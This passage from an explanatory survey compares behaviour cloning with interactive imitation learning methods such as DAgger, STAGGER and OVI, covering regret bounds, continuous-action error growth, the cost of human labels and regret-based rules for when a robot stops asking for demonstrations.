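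Dropping the constants flatters the newer bound. For the shared policy with 1,000 trajectories, R log B/N is about 0.7, far below the 5 from the older formula. With the constants restored and δ set to 5%, the newer bound is 5.8 and the older one 2.2. The newer one becomes smaller only when the horizon passes about 26 steps. (The comparison is rough, because one bound is an average and the other holds with 95% probability.)

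Foster and colleagues also proved a lower bound that cast doubt on the benefit of interaction. They found a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies on which every algorithm, interactive or not, has a regret of at least order H/N. A learner can easily recover from mistakes in this task, unlike in the bad state. No interactive algorithm can therefore improve on R log B/N for every set of candidate policies. Interaction can still help with particular sets, including those with separate entries for each step.

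They tested the prediction on several simulated tasks, using neural networks of the same design for the expert and the learner. On a two-legged walker and the Atari game BeamRider, regret did not rise significantly when they made the runs longer and rescaled the rewards to keep the expert's score the same. Regret did rise in a task about closing brackets in the right order, which they attribute to the more complex policy that longer strings require.

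An expert who acts at random in some states makes learning slower. The main term in the bound then becomes σ√(log B/N), where σ measures how much the expert's random choices affect its score. Halving the regret takes four times as many trajectories instead of twice as many.

### When recordings fall short

A person teaching a robot may well break these assumptions. The person can feel things the robot can't sense, or react to something outside the camera's view, so no policy available to the robot matches theirs. Foster and colleagues show that behaviour cloning that counts mismatches can then have regret of order RHε, where ε is the error rate of the best available policy. If R and H are both 10 and the error rate is 1%, the regret is about one point out of ten, and more trajectories won't remove it.

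Three papers from 2026 examine what interaction adds in such cases. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (Zhang, Gai and colleagues, 2026) compared training a student language model on recorded answers from a teacher model with interactive training, in which the student wrote the answers and the teacher scored how likely it would have been to write the same thing. When the teacher was a further-trained copy of the student, so that the student could certainly represent the teacher's policy, recordings were enough to match the teacher on number puzzles and mathematics problems. Interaction improved neither accuracy nor training speed. When the teacher was a much larger model, the student trained on recordings fell well short of it. The paper also proves that recordings can be inadequate in this way even with a horizon of 1, where errors have no time to build up.

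A learner that can't reproduce the expert's choices may still be able to estimate what each action is worth. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, prove that this is enough if the learner can ask the expert about the states it reaches itself. It isn't enough with recordings alone, where the number of trajectories has to grow with the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policy. They tested their algorithm, OVI, with networks narrower than the expert's, using ten recorded trajectories or ten rounds of questions. It did better than behaviour cloning and DAgger, and the advantage was largest for the narrowest networks. But its guarantee does not imply a saving in labour, because the number of questions grows with the fifth power of the horizon, even when the maximum score stays fixed.

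The third problem is that the expert can make mistakes. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) suppose that at each step the expert takes an unintended action with probability η, and that the goal is for the learner to match what the expert would achieve without mistakes. In the worst case, the number of recorded trajectories the learner needs grows in proportion to (1 − η)^−(H+2), where H is the number of steps in a run. At the 14% error rate of Trinh and colleagues' volunteers, this factor is about 6 for a run of 10 steps and nearly 5 million for a run of 100.

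The reason is that long runs almost always contain a slip. If the expert slips on 14% of steps, 22% of 10-step runs contain no slip, but only about three in ten million 100-step runs do. An early slip can take the rest of a recording through states that a careful expert would never enter. If the learner chooses the actions and only asks the expert for advice, a bad answer spoils one label and the run continues. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of runs needed then grows only as H². This is a stronger argument for interaction than the older one about compounding error, at least for long tasks and fallible teachers, though real slips are probably less random than those in the model.

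### Continuous actions

All the bounds so far rely on the learner sometimes choosing exactly the expert's action. That is reasonable when the actions are four moves on a grid, but a steering angle can take any value in a range. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple example in which a learner sees N points on a curve and has to predict the rest. Its typical error can fall to about 1/N even if it never predicts a new value exactly. If we count mismatches, the learner is wrong every time, so the earlier proofs give no useful bound. With continuous actions, the learner's performance depends instead on whether small errors stay small.

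Simchowitz and colleagues construct tasks in which a smooth, deterministic expert controls a machine that would settle by itself after a push. The learner's error is small on the expert's states, but once the learner is in control, its error is larger by a factor of at least 1.05^H, where H is the horizon, until it reaches a ceiling. This factor is about 130 for a horizon of 100 and 17,000 for a horizon of 200. The result applies to any method that uses only recordings and produces a "simple" policy, meaning a smooth rule that depends on the current state, possibly with the same random noise added everywhere.

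If the machine doesn't settle by itself, the factor can be 2^H even with no restriction on the policy. If the learner's error on the expert's states falls as 1/N, each extra step in the task then doubles the number of trajectories needed to keep the final error the same, so twenty extra steps multiply it by about a million.

The proof uses two machines that look identical in the recordings, because the expert's runs only show movement in one direction and both machines respond the same way there. They respond differently to a sideways push, and the correction that steadies one makes the other unstable. The learner makes a small sideways error, and the recordings don't show how to correct it. Any smooth rule that agrees with the expert along the recorded direction will make at least one of the machines drift further and further off.

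In a one-dimensional version, let x be the distance off course, and suppose that each step multiplies it by either 1.1 or −1.1, but the learner doesn't know which. The learner can add a correction of k times x, so the multiplier becomes 1.1 + k or −1.1 + k. One of these is at least 1.1 in size, whatever k is. An error of 1 millimetre can therefore grow to about 12 centimetres in 50 steps.

In simulations of one of the constructed tasks, Simchowitz and colleagues found that as training went on, the policy's error on held-out expert data fell while its error when performing the task rose. Held-out error, the usual check on training, can therefore be misleading when used to decide whether enough demonstrations have been collected.

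The same paper shows that better-spread data can prevent the exponential growth. If the expert can steady the machine after a disturbance, and its states vary smoothly in every direction around its usual path, the bound on the error of ordinary behaviour cloning grows only in proportion to the horizon.

Such a spread can be obtained without questioning the expert. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses two alternatives. If the machine settles by itself, the policy can output a short sequence of actions and carry it out without taking new observations, which gives errors time to die away. Many robot arms settle this way because a low-level controller holds them to the commanded position. If the machine doesn't settle by itself, the data has to be collected differently. In some of the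 recorded runs, the computer adds a small random push to each of the expert's actions, so the recordings show how the expert corrects the resulting errors.

This method has to record the action the expert intended, without the random push, or the learner will copy the noise. Some runs also have to stay undisturbed, because the pushes shift the whole path slightly and a learner trained only on disturbed runs would copy the shift. The method collects all its data in a single round, without training a policy and going back to the expert. On a simulated running robot, it did about as well as methods that return to the expert repeatedly.

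For tasks like these, the number of trajectories is not very informative unless we also know how they were spread. Even thousands of flawless runs may contain no corrections, as with ALVINN's competent drivers. A smaller number of disturbed runs could be more useful, though they may also be harder for a human operator, who has to counteract the disturbance while doing the task.

### Planning with worst-case bounds

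These formulas can't predict how many demonstrations a particular robot will need. In the five-by-five grid, if the robot always starts in the bottom left corner, one trajectory is enough because the robot only has to repeat it. But with 25 states and a horizon of 8, the formula requires 25 × 64 / 0.4 = 4,000 trajectories, ignoring constants, to guarantee that the robot loses at most 5% of the maximum score. The number is so much larger because the formula also has to cover harder tasks than this one, with many rare states and no way to recover from a mistake.

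The quantities in the formulas are also hard to determine outside textbook problems. A robot with a camera has no useful count of states. The engineer rarely knows whether the network can represent what the person is doing, and if it can't, the bound of Foster and colleagues in its basic form doesn't apply. Lower bounds also need caution, because the proof that asking the person questions is no better than using recordings relies on one awkward task. A person teaching a robot to stack plates, where most errors are easy to fix, may still gain a lot by correcting it.

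The bounds are more useful for checking data already collected. A researcher can train the robot on a quarter of the trajectories, then half, then all of them, and test each version in use. Under the assumptions of either discrete bound, the regret should eventually fall towards zero. If it levels off well above zero, the network may be unable to represent the person's policy, or may be copying the person's mistakes. If the robot does well on held-out recordings but badly when it runs by itself, small errors are probably growing. More trajectories of the same kind are unlikely to fix any of these problems, and the person's time would be better spent on corrections, on disturbed runs, or on giving the robot the information it lacks.

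## Mathematical results when the cost is counted in labelled states

Foster and colleagues proved that no interactive method can improve on behaviour cloning for every set of candidate policies. They counted runs, so a run counted the same whether the person labelled one state during it or a hundred. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, counted labelled states instead and found that interactive methods can need far fewer of them than behaviour cloning.

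In the task used for the earlier proof, the robot starts in one of two states and stays there for all H steps. A recording of a run repeats the same state and action H times, so the person supplies H labelled states that carry the information of one. An interactive learner can ask for just one label per run. Both learners need on the order of H/ε runs to bring the regret down to ε, but learning from recordings takes on the order of H²/ε labelled states, while the interactive learner needs only on the order of H/ε. With a horizon of 100, that is roughly a hundred times fewer.

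### The price of an answer

Li and Zhang define two kinds of query. In a trajectory query, the expert gives an action for every state in one of the learner's runs. In a state query, the expert gives an action for a single state.

Each state-action pair from an ordinary recording costs 1 unit, and each answer to a state query costs C units, where C is at least 1. The researchers expect labelling a finished run to cost more than recording a new one. Since H separate answers can replace labelling a whole run of H steps, each answer should also cost more than one recorded action. C depends on the application, and they don't estimate it for any real one.

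The comparison also depends on μ from DAgger's guarantee, the most that a single mistake can cost, which researchers call *recoverability*. In the definition that Foster and colleagues give,

μ = max [ Q(s, expert's action) − Q(s, a) ],

where the maximum is over all states, actions and steps. Q(s, a) is the expected reward from taking action a in state s and following the expert from then on. (Li and Zhang print the difference the other way round, which suits costs but not rewards. With rewards, it would limit how much a deviation could gain, so their results need the version above.)

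On the dry five-by-five grid, μ is 2 points, one for the wrong move and one to undo it. If the centre square is muddy, entering it loses 9 more points than entering a dry square, so stepping down into it from the square above loses 11. One muddy square therefore raises μ from 2 to 11, even if the learner rarely goes near it.

### One question per run

Li and Zhang's algorithm is called STAGGER, short for "State-wise DAgger". It repeats four steps.

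1. The learner runs its current policy from start to finish.
2. The algorithm picks one of the visited states at random.
3. The expert gives the right action for that state.
4. The learner updates its policy before the next run.

The final policy is a mixture. At the start of each run, it picks one of the policies from the training rounds at random and follows it to the end. If the expert is deterministic and its policy is one of B candidates, then after n labels, with probability at least 1 − δ,

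regret ≤ μH [log B + 2 log(1/δ)] / n.

The factor μH comes from counting mistakes. Each wrong action adds at most μ to the regret, so the regret is at most μ times the expected number of wrong actions in a run. That number is H times the chance of a wrong action in a state picked at random from the learner's own run, and the expert labels exactly these states.

The log B comes from how the learner narrows down the candidates. Suppose each candidate is deterministic. The learner starts with equal weight on all of them and chooses each action with probability equal to the share of remaining weight on candidates that would choose it. Each label eliminates the candidates that disagree with it. If the learner was likely to be wrong, the label removes much of the remaining weight. This can't happen often, because the expert's own policy is never eliminated and keeps its original weight of 1/B.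 The learner's chances of error, added up over all the questions, come to at most log B. With 1,000 candidates that is about 7, whether the expert answers a hundred questions or ten thousand. The δ term allows for bad luck in which states come up.

Asking about one state at a time also lets the learner use each answer immediately. If the expert labels a whole run, the learner receives H answers before it can update its policy, and many may concern states that a slightly better policy would have avoided.

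### Comparing the two at equal cost

With the effort it takes to give n answers, the person could have recorded Cn states, or Cn/H trajectories. With that many trajectories, the behaviour cloning bound on regret is of order RH log B/(Cn), where R is the maximum total reward. STAGGER's bound is of order μH log B/n. This is μC/R times the behaviour cloning bound, so STAGGER's bound is lower when C is less than R/μ.

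Suppose a run has 100 steps worth up to one point each, so R = 100, and a wrong action loses at most 2 points. There are 50 states and four actions, so log B is about 69. The expert answers 10,000 questions.

| Price of an answer, C | Trajectories for the same cost | Behaviour cloning bound | STAGGER bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 69 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 500 | 13.9 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
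| 60 | 6,000 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

STAGGER's bound is ten times lower at C = 5 and 20% higher at C = 60. These figures leave out constants and δ. Including them, with δ set to 5%, raises the break-even value of C from 50 to about 390, but much of that increase may only reflect how tight each proof is. The safest reading is that interaction has a clear advantage in theory when C is well below R/μ. If one mistake can ruin the whole run, μ is close to R and the break-even value of C is close to 1, so interaction has little or no advantage.

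The table also leaves out the robot's time. STAGGER needs a new run for every label, and Li and Zhang assume that these runs can be ignored. At ten seconds a run, 10,000 labels would take a real robot arm about 28 hours. As a compromise, Li and Zhang suggest asking for labels on a batch of perhaps 50 states from each run.

### Starting from recordings

Many projects already have some recordings. WARM-STAGGER, also by Li and Zhang, first discards every candidate policy that disagrees with a recorded action, then runs STAGGER on the rest. Its regret is of the order of the smaller of two bounds, one for the recordings and one for the answers. The logarithm in the bound for the recordings can be up to H times larger than in ordinary behaviour cloning, though Li and Zhang suspect this increase is avoidable. To choose one method in advance by comparing the two bounds, an engineer would need to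 know R and μ.

The combination can also do much better than either source alone. Li and Zhang construct a task in which an agent walks along the edge of a cliff.

- On the edge, any wrong action sends the agent over, and it can't get back. The right action usually keeps it on the edge but occasionally leaves it on a safe slope.
- On the slope, the right action leads back to the edge. A wrong one leads to a rest area.
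- In the rest area, the agent is stuck until it takes the right action.

The expert never enters the rest area, so recordings don't show how to leave it. A learner trained only on recordings has to see nearly every slope state to avoid getting stuck. STAGGER's early policies fall off the cliff almost at once, so most of its questions are about the bottom. With WARM-STAGGER, the agent learns from the recordings to stay on the edge. When it later strays into the rest area, it spends most of the run there, so a randomly chosen question is likely to be about that state, and one answer is enough to teach it how to leave.

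In a task with S states, learning from recordings alone can leave a regret of order H even with a number of trajectories proportional to S. STAGGER alone can leave the same order of regret even with a number of labels proportional to HS. Ignoring logarithmic factors, WARM-STAGGER needs only about S/H trajectories and, in the proof, three questions to match the expert with probability above one half.

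Another simulation used a version with 200 edge states, 1,000 slope states and a horizon of 100. When WARM-STAGGER started with eight recorded trajectories (800 states), it clearly did better than both other methods for the same number of labels. With only two trajectories, it still had to learn the edge by falling off. Behaviour cloning performed poorly even when its recordings covered 80% of the slope states, so high coverage can be misleading if a single important state is missing.

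### Experiments with a program as the expert

Li and Zhang tested their methods on Ant, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2D, four simulated walking and running tasks from the MuJoCo benchmark. The expert was a trained neural network, and the learner had the same design. Each run lasted up to 1,000 steps, and they repeated every experiment ten times.

When each answer counted the same as one recorded action, STAGGER learned faster and more consistently than behaviour cloning. With half as many labels, it still matched or beat behaviour cloning on several tasks, which suggests that an answer was worth at least two recorded actions on those tasks. The advantage was smaller on Ant and Hopper, the easier tasks.

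STAGGER's labels covered much more varied states than the same number of behaviour cloning labels. Behaviour cloning received its states in order along the expert's runs. The main comparison of all three methods allowed 400 labels on the easier tasks and 1,200 on the harder ones. For behaviour cloning, 400 labels covered less than half of one full run, while STAGGER's 400 came from 400 different runs. Even the longest experiments used only 4,000 labels, or about four full recorded runs. Some of STAGGER's advantage may therefore come from spreading the labels out, which a person could partly achieve by recording short pieces from many starting points.

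On Ant and HalfCheetah, a version of DAgger in which the expert labels whole runs (trajectory queries) did clearly worse than STAGGER with the same number of labels, and often worse than behaviour cloning. The early policies performed badly, but the expert still had to label everything they did. The gap was smaller on Hopper and Walker2D, where the simulator ends a run when the robot falls over.

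At C = 2, WARM-STAGGER did better than both rivals with a suitable share of recordings. The experiments used shares of an eighth, a quarter and a half. But C was only an accounting assumption. A neural network can answer a question about an isolated state as easily as it can control a run, so the results don't indicate what C would be for a person.

In a larger comparison from September 2026, Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues trained a simulated arm to push objects aside until it could grasp a target (*Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*). The expert was again a program. With 26,373 labels in each case, the learner succeeded 87.8% of the time when the training included states it had reached itself, and 66.7% when all the states came from the expert's runs. The expert gave a probability for each of 16 possible movements, which is more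 information than a person would normally give in one answer.

The teacher could also see every object, while the arm blocked part of the learner's view. Two situations that required different actions could therefore look the same to the learner. This violates the STAGGER bound's assumption that the learner can represent the expert's policy.

### When the learner can't represent the expert's policy

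Viano and colleagues address this case by having the learner estimate what each action is worth. Values can be much simpler than policies. On the dry grid, every shortest route scores the same, but the expert always goes right and then up. A learner that copies the expert has to reproduce this habit, but a learner can get the same score by knowing only that an action is good if it brings the robot closer to the goal.

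The OVI algorithm starts with a set of candidate value functions. Each one estimates the total reward from taking an action and then following the expert, and the set must include the true function. OVI learns the policy for the first step of the run, then for the second, and so on. At each step, it does the following:

1. The learner runs the policy it has so far to reach a batch of states, and the expert gives an action for each.
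2. The learner starts with a policy that chooses every action equally often.
3. The algorithm finds the candidate value function under which the expert's answers are furthest ahead of the learner's choices.
4. The learner raises the probability of actions that this function rates highly.
5. The algorithm repeats steps 3 and 4 using the same answers, then averages the policies.

By the end, the expert should not be much better than the learner under any candidate function. The true function is one of the candidates, so the learner must be nearly as good as the expert under it too. OVI finishes each step before moving to the next because the policy for earlier steps determines which states come up later. The states at each step therefore stay the same while the algorithm adjusts the policy for that step.

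The number of answers it needs to bring the regret down to ε is of order

H⁵R⁴ log A log(M/δ) / ε⁴,

where A is the number of actions and M the number of candidate value functions. With a horizon of 10, one point for success and a target regret of 0.1, that is a billion answers before the logarithms. A variant called OVI+ reduces the main factor to H³R²/ε², or 100,000 answers, but the learner still needs about a billion runs. For comparison, STAGGER's bound gives 100 labels before the logarithm if μ is 1 and the learner can represent the expert's policy.

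Viano and colleagues prove a weakness of learning from recordings alone that appears even in tasks with only two steps and two candidate value functions. Another result covers learners that choose actions only by their estimated values. For any such learner working from recordings, there is a three-state task on which it loses at least a quarter of a point on average, however many recordings it has.

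The difficulty arises, for example, at a fork where both paths are equally good for someone who knows the way, but the expert always goes left. A learner that chooses only by value has no reason to prefer left, so it goes right half the time and reaches a place missing from the recordings, where it has to guess what to do. A single question about the right-hand path can help, while more recordings of the expert going left won't. In the tasks used for the more general result, one answer in a state the expert never visits is enough for OVI to succeed.

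The experiments with narrow networks used four simple control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart. The expert had two layers of 64 neurons. Behaviour cloning and DAgger performed well when the learner was the same size as the expert, and OVI still did well with only 2 neurons per layer. SPOIL, a value-based method that uses only recordings, generally deteriorated faster than OVI as the networks narrowed, which supports the theory that the learner needs both values and interaction. The experiments used a simplified version of OVI with one policy for all steps, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to it.

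In another simulation, OVI soon earned nearly as much reward as the expert, but its behaviour stayed as different from the expert's as before. DAgger came to behave more like the expert, but its reward improved more slowly. OVI's approach is good if only the reward matters, but someone who also cares how the robot does the job may prefer closer imitation of the expert.

*Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) found a related pattern when it compared ordinary DAgger with behaviour cloning on 100 random grids, using a perfect simulated expert. DAgger did better when the learner was a simple linear classifier that couldn't represent the expert's policy. Both methods learned equally fast with deep decision trees, which could represent it.

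### Can a person label an isolated state?

These bounds all assume that a person can name the right action as reliably as they can perform it. Laskey and colleagues tested this with ten students, who taught a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster. Each student first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. They then gave 40 more with the controller and, separately, labelled 40 of the robot's own attempts by watching videos and marking with a mouse what it should have done. Policies trained with the extra controller demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with about 40% for those trained with the mouse labels.

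Part of the reason may be that the robot's attempts led to awkward states that were harder to learn from. The labels were also poor. Five of the students controlled the arm and then tried to mark the same movements on a video. The correlation between their labels and their original commands was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for moving the arm in and out. *RoboCopilot (2025)*, which describes a system for teaching a two-armed robot, also calls labelling after the fact quite difficult for people, especially when the robot is handling objects.

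Drone pilots had similar trouble in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues, 2012), which used DAgger to teach a small drone to fly between trees. The drone flew itself while a pilot moved a joystick to show what it should do. Because the joystick had no effect on the drone, the pilot tended to turn too far, and also reacted late when the drone did something unexpected. The researchers added a line on the screen to show roughly where each command would lead, and let the pilot label recorded video at a third of normal speed. These changes improved the labels, and after three rounds of training the pilot no longer had to intervene in the indoor tests.

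How much a video is slowed down for labelling gives a rough estimate of C. Labelling a minute of flight took three minutes, so each label took at least three times as long as a recorded action. The pilot also had to be ready to take over during the flight to prevent crashes, which brings C closer to 4. Laskey and colleagues showed their videos at half speed, which suggests a C of at least 2. These values would be well below the break-even value of 50 in the example above if the labels were as accurate as recorded actions.

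STAGGER's questions would probably take more of the person's time than that, because each one concerns a different run and the person has to understand a new scene every time. Cowling's recordings of a robot arm had 30 frames a second, so each recorded state took a thirtieth of a second of the person's time. If answering one isolated question took three seconds, C would be 90, or 30 if the recordings had 10 frames a second. A higher frame rate therefore raises C, but it usually also lowers μ, because a wrong action does less harm when it lasts a thirtieth of a second than when it lasts a tenth. The break-even value R/μ then rises along with C, so the choice of frame rate matters less than the change in C alone would imply.

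Setting a higher cost doesn't account for wrong answers, however. WARM-STAGGER discards any policy that disagrees with a recording, so a single mistake by the person could eliminate the policy they meant to teach, and most long recordings contain mistakes. A practical version would have to tolerate some disagreement, as the neural networks in the experiments do.

Random labelling errors are easier to tolerate than systematic ones. When Laskey and colleagues replaced 30% of the labels in their grid simulations with random ones, both methods still reached the expert's performance but needed more data. More labels would not correct a systematic error, such as a pilot always turning too far.

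Letting the person take control for a few seconds avoids much of this problem, because they can see what their actions do and adjust. They also label a series of states after looking at the scene only once. Li and Zhang acknowledge that such a short correction may take less effort than a separate question about each state in it, but their cost C doesn't cover that case.

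## Experiments on when a learner can stop asking for demonstrations

The guarantees for labelled states describe how regret falls as answers accumulate, but a teacher can't use them to decide when to stop without knowing how bad the worst single mistake could be. Trinh and colleagues have the robot decide when to stop. After each demonstration, it estimates how far its policy could fall short of the best one and stops asking once that shortfall is small enough.

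*Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) is the source of the calculation behind this. Its example is a hospital robot that people have taught to lift patients out of bed. Before relying on the robot, the staff would want an upper limit on how much worse it performs than an ideal robot. Nobody has written down the true reward, so Brown and Niekum calculate the shortfall under many different rewards that could explain the demonstrations. Trinh and colleagues turned this calculation into a rule for when to stop asking for demonstrations, and measured how often the robot stops at the right time.

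### Estimating regret when the reward is unknown

The robot has enough demonstrations when

P(regret ≤ ε | D) ≥ α.

D is the set of demonstrations so far, ε is the largest regret the teacher will accept, and α is the confidence the teacher wants, usually 0.95. After each new demonstration, the robot checks this condition in five steps.

1. It updates its beliefs about the reward, which it takes to be a weighted sum of known features. All weights start out equally plausible. The robot then makes a random walk through the possible weights, spending more time on those that explain the demonstrations well, and draws N sample rewards from the walk. (Statisticians call this Markov chain Monte Carlo.)
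2. It takes the single most probable reward and plans the best policy for it. This is the policy it would use if it stopped now.
3. It calculates the regret of that policy under each of the N sample rewards.
4. It sorts the N regrets and picks one near the top of the list.
5. If that regret is at most ε, the robot stops. Otherwise it asks for another demonstration.

The regret in step 3 is normalised:

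regret = (V\* − V_robot) / (V\* − V_random),

where V\* is the average score of the best policy under the sample reward, V_robot is that of the robot's policy, and V_random is that of a policy that picks every action at random. If the best policy averages 3 points, the robot's 1 point and the random one −7, the normalised regret is 2/10, or 0.2. Without this step, ε would have no clear meaning. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change which behaviour is best, but it makes the raw regret ten times as large. On the normalised scale, 0 is always as good as possible and 1 is no better than random.

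### The quantile step in numbers

Suppose the robot has drawn 100 sample rewards, and its policy is the best possible under 90 of them. Under the other ten, its regrets are 0.02, 0.04, 0.07, 0.10, 0.14, 0.18, 0.22, 0.27, 0.34 and 0.61. The teacher accepts a regret of up to 0.3 and wants 95% confidence.

The obvious choice is the 95th value in the sorted list, 0.14, which would let the robot stop. But another hundred samples would give a different 95th value, and about 62% of the time it would be lower than the true 95% point. The robot therefore picks a higher position,

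j = Nα + 1.645 √(Nα(1 − α)) − ½, rounded up,

where 1.645 is the figure for being 95% sure of not underestimating. Here j is 95 + 3.59 − 0.5 = 98.09, which rounds up to 99. The 99th value is 0.34, so the robot asks for another demonstration.

With more samples, the robot can be less cautious. If it has 1,000, it picks the 961st, which is much closer to the plain 95% point. But if the teacher wants α = 0.99, the robot needs at least 299 samples. With only 100, even the largest would fall below the true 99% point 37% of the time. The correction assumes that the samples are independent. Neighbouring steps of a random walk are similar, so the real confidence is somewhat lower unless the robot spaces its samples out.

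Trinh and colleagues first checked the estimate on five-by-five grids with four features. After one or two demonstrations, the estimate was high, as it should be. After five or six, it was close to zero, and so was the gap between it and the true regret, which only the experimenters knew. The estimate was a correct upper limit on the true regret in almost every grid.

### Simulated tests against two simpler rules

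The main simulations compared this rule with two rules adapted from ordinary supervised learning. Under the *convergence* rule, the robot stops when its policy has stayed the same for a set number of demonstrations in a row. Under the *validation* rule, it holds out, say, every fifth demonstration and stops when its policy agrees with all the held-out demonstrations.

The tests used many random versions of the two discrete environments (the gridworld and the driving game) and the two continuous ones (the moon lander and the lava task). The regret rule used α = 0.95 and thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5.

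To score accuracy, Trinh and colleagues used the F1 score,

F1 = TP / (TP + ½(FP + FN)).

TP counts the cases in which the robot stopped and its true regret was within the threshold. FP counts false stops, where the regret was still too high, and FN counts cases in which the robot kept asking although its policy was already good enough. With 90 correct stops, ten false stops and no false negatives, F1 is about 0.95.

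In the discrete environments, the regret rule scored close to 1.00 at every threshold. The convergence rule needed a median of 12% fewer demonstrations but was wrong much more often. A policy can stay the same because the last few demonstrations were alike. For example, three moves in a row across dry floor on the grid would leave the policy unchanged and give the learner no information about mud.

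The validation rule needed many more demonstrations than the regret rule, which used at least 25% fewer in the discrete environments. This is partly because the robot can't learn from the demonstrations it sets aside for validation. The validation rule also requires the robot to match the teacher's actions exactly. On dry floor, going up first is as good as going right first, but a robot that goes up first would fail the check if the teacher went right first.

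In the continuous environments, the regret rule needed fewer demonstrations than the other two rules. The reward was harder to infer there, so the robot's best guess kept changing, and under the other two rules it kept asking for demonstrations. Across all the tests, the regret rule was significantly more accurate than the convergence rule. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from the validation rule's, so its main advantage over that rule is that it takes less work from the people giving demonstrations.

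An F1 score weights both kinds of error equally, but their consequences differ. A robot that asks for too many demonstrations wastes the teacher's time, while one that stops asking too early may later drop a patient. Evaluations should therefore count false stops separately, as Trinh and colleagues do in their experiment with mistaken teachers.

The experiments also tested a version for robots that already have a safe but mediocre policy. The robot stops asking for demonstrations once it is confident of beating that policy by a chosen percentage, so it uses a low quantile of the improvement instead of a high quantile of the regret. F1 was 0.99 in the continuous environments. In the discrete ones, it fell from 1.00 with a 20% improvement target to 0.95 with a 60% target, because the robot kept asking when it was already good enough. The formula divides the improvement by the old policy's score,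 so it gives the wrong sign when that score is negative, and a rise from −10 to −5 would come out as a 50% loss.

### Teachers who make mistakes

Accuracy stayed above 95% until about 30% of the simulated demonstrations were suboptimal. False stops rose faster, but stayed below 5% until about 20% were suboptimal.

The number of demonstrations showed no clear trend as the teacher got worse. Ideally, a robot would ask for more demonstrations when its teacher is unreliable. This robot can't detect that because β, the setting for how reliably the teacher picks the best action, is fixed in advance.

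A simple case shows how much the assumed error rate matters. Suppose only two rewards are possible, and they call for different moves in one square. If the robot assumes that people slip 1% of the time, a single move makes it 99% sure which reward is right, and it stops. If people actually slip 14% of the time, it will settle on the wrong reward 14% of the time. A robot that assumed 14% would be only 86% sure after one move and would ask for another. Two matching moves would make it about 97% sure. Trinh and colleagues suggest estimating each teacher's error rate in a short calibration session before teaching starts.

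### Letting the robot choose the question

The simulations described so far used demonstrations from random states. In the two discrete environments, Trinh and colleagues also let the robot choose the state. It calculated the high-quantile regret for each state it could start from, then asked for a demonstration from the state with the highest value. This reduced the share of states needed by about 13%, with no loss of accuracy.

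They took this way of choosing from *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019), which had already combined it with a stopping rule. The robot in that paper stops when the regret estimate is below the threshold for every starting state. This is stricter than the later rule, which averages over the starting states, so good results in some states can offset a bad result in another.

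Brown and colleagues show how the alternative, asking wherever the expert's action is hardest to predict, wastes questions. In one of their grids, every route from the right-hand side crosses a blue square. A robot using this method asks its second question there, although it can't avoid blue whatever the answer. The risk-based robot asks about a yellow square that it could avoid. In a simulated highway task, the risk-based method shifted to asking about rare situations as the number of initial demonstrations grew.

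The time a robot takes to choose a question also matters when a person is waiting. Brown and colleagues tested questions in which the robot shows a run and the person marks the good and bad parts. The robot learned more from each question with a rival method, ARC, than with the risk-based method. But ARC took 866 seconds to choose each question, which is longer than most teachers would wait, while the risk-based method took a hundredth of a second.

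*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how choosing the riskiest state can also go wrong. A robot makes two choices in a row. The first gains or loses 2 points and the second gains or loses 10, but the robot doesn't know which option gains points and which loses them. Ignoring discounting, a run from the first choice could fall 24 points short of the best, and a run from the second could fall 20 short. The risk-based robot therefore asks about the first choice, even though most of the risk there comes from the second. If half of all runs start at each choice, the expected regret is 11 points. Asking about the first choice lowers it to 10, while asking about the second lowers it to 1.

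Bajgar and colleagues instead have the robot ask for the demonstration it expects to show most about where its policy is wrong. For every state and alternative action, the robot considers whether its current choice is at least as good, slightly worse or much worse. It then picks the starting state from which it expects a demonstration to remove the most uncertainty about these comparisons. Another version gives more weight to states the robot is likely to visit.

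They tested this version on ten-by-ten grids with a random reward in every square and only two possible starting squares. Within 50 single-state answers, the robot's true regret was zero, and it was at least 90% confident that its regret was below 0.1. Both the risk-based method and the new method without the extra weighting did worse, so the gain came from ignoring squares that the robot would rarely enter. On eight-by-eight grids where runs could start anywhere, the new method and the risk-based one performed about equally well.

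Another rival method looked for whole runs in which the expert's actions would be least predictable. One grid contained a "jail" that the agent could never leave. All actions are equally good there, so the expert's choices are as unpredictable as possible. With this method, the agent asked about the jail every time and learned nothing useful.

### Why older guarantees require millions of demonstrations

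Trinh and colleagues compared their rule with two earlier guarantees for inverse reinforcement learning. At a threshold of 0.1, the earlier guarantees require 1,624,056 and 3,654,126 demonstrations. Even at 0.5, they require 64,963 and 146,166.

The first guarantee comes from Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their learner records how often the expert encounters each feature, such as mud, with later steps counting for less. It then finds a policy that encounters the features equally often. If the match is close, the policy scores about as well as the expert under any weights on those features. The number of trajectories that is enough for this is

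m = 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ),

where k is the number of features, γ is the discount factor and δ is the allowed chance of failure. With four features, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, this gives the 1.6 million.

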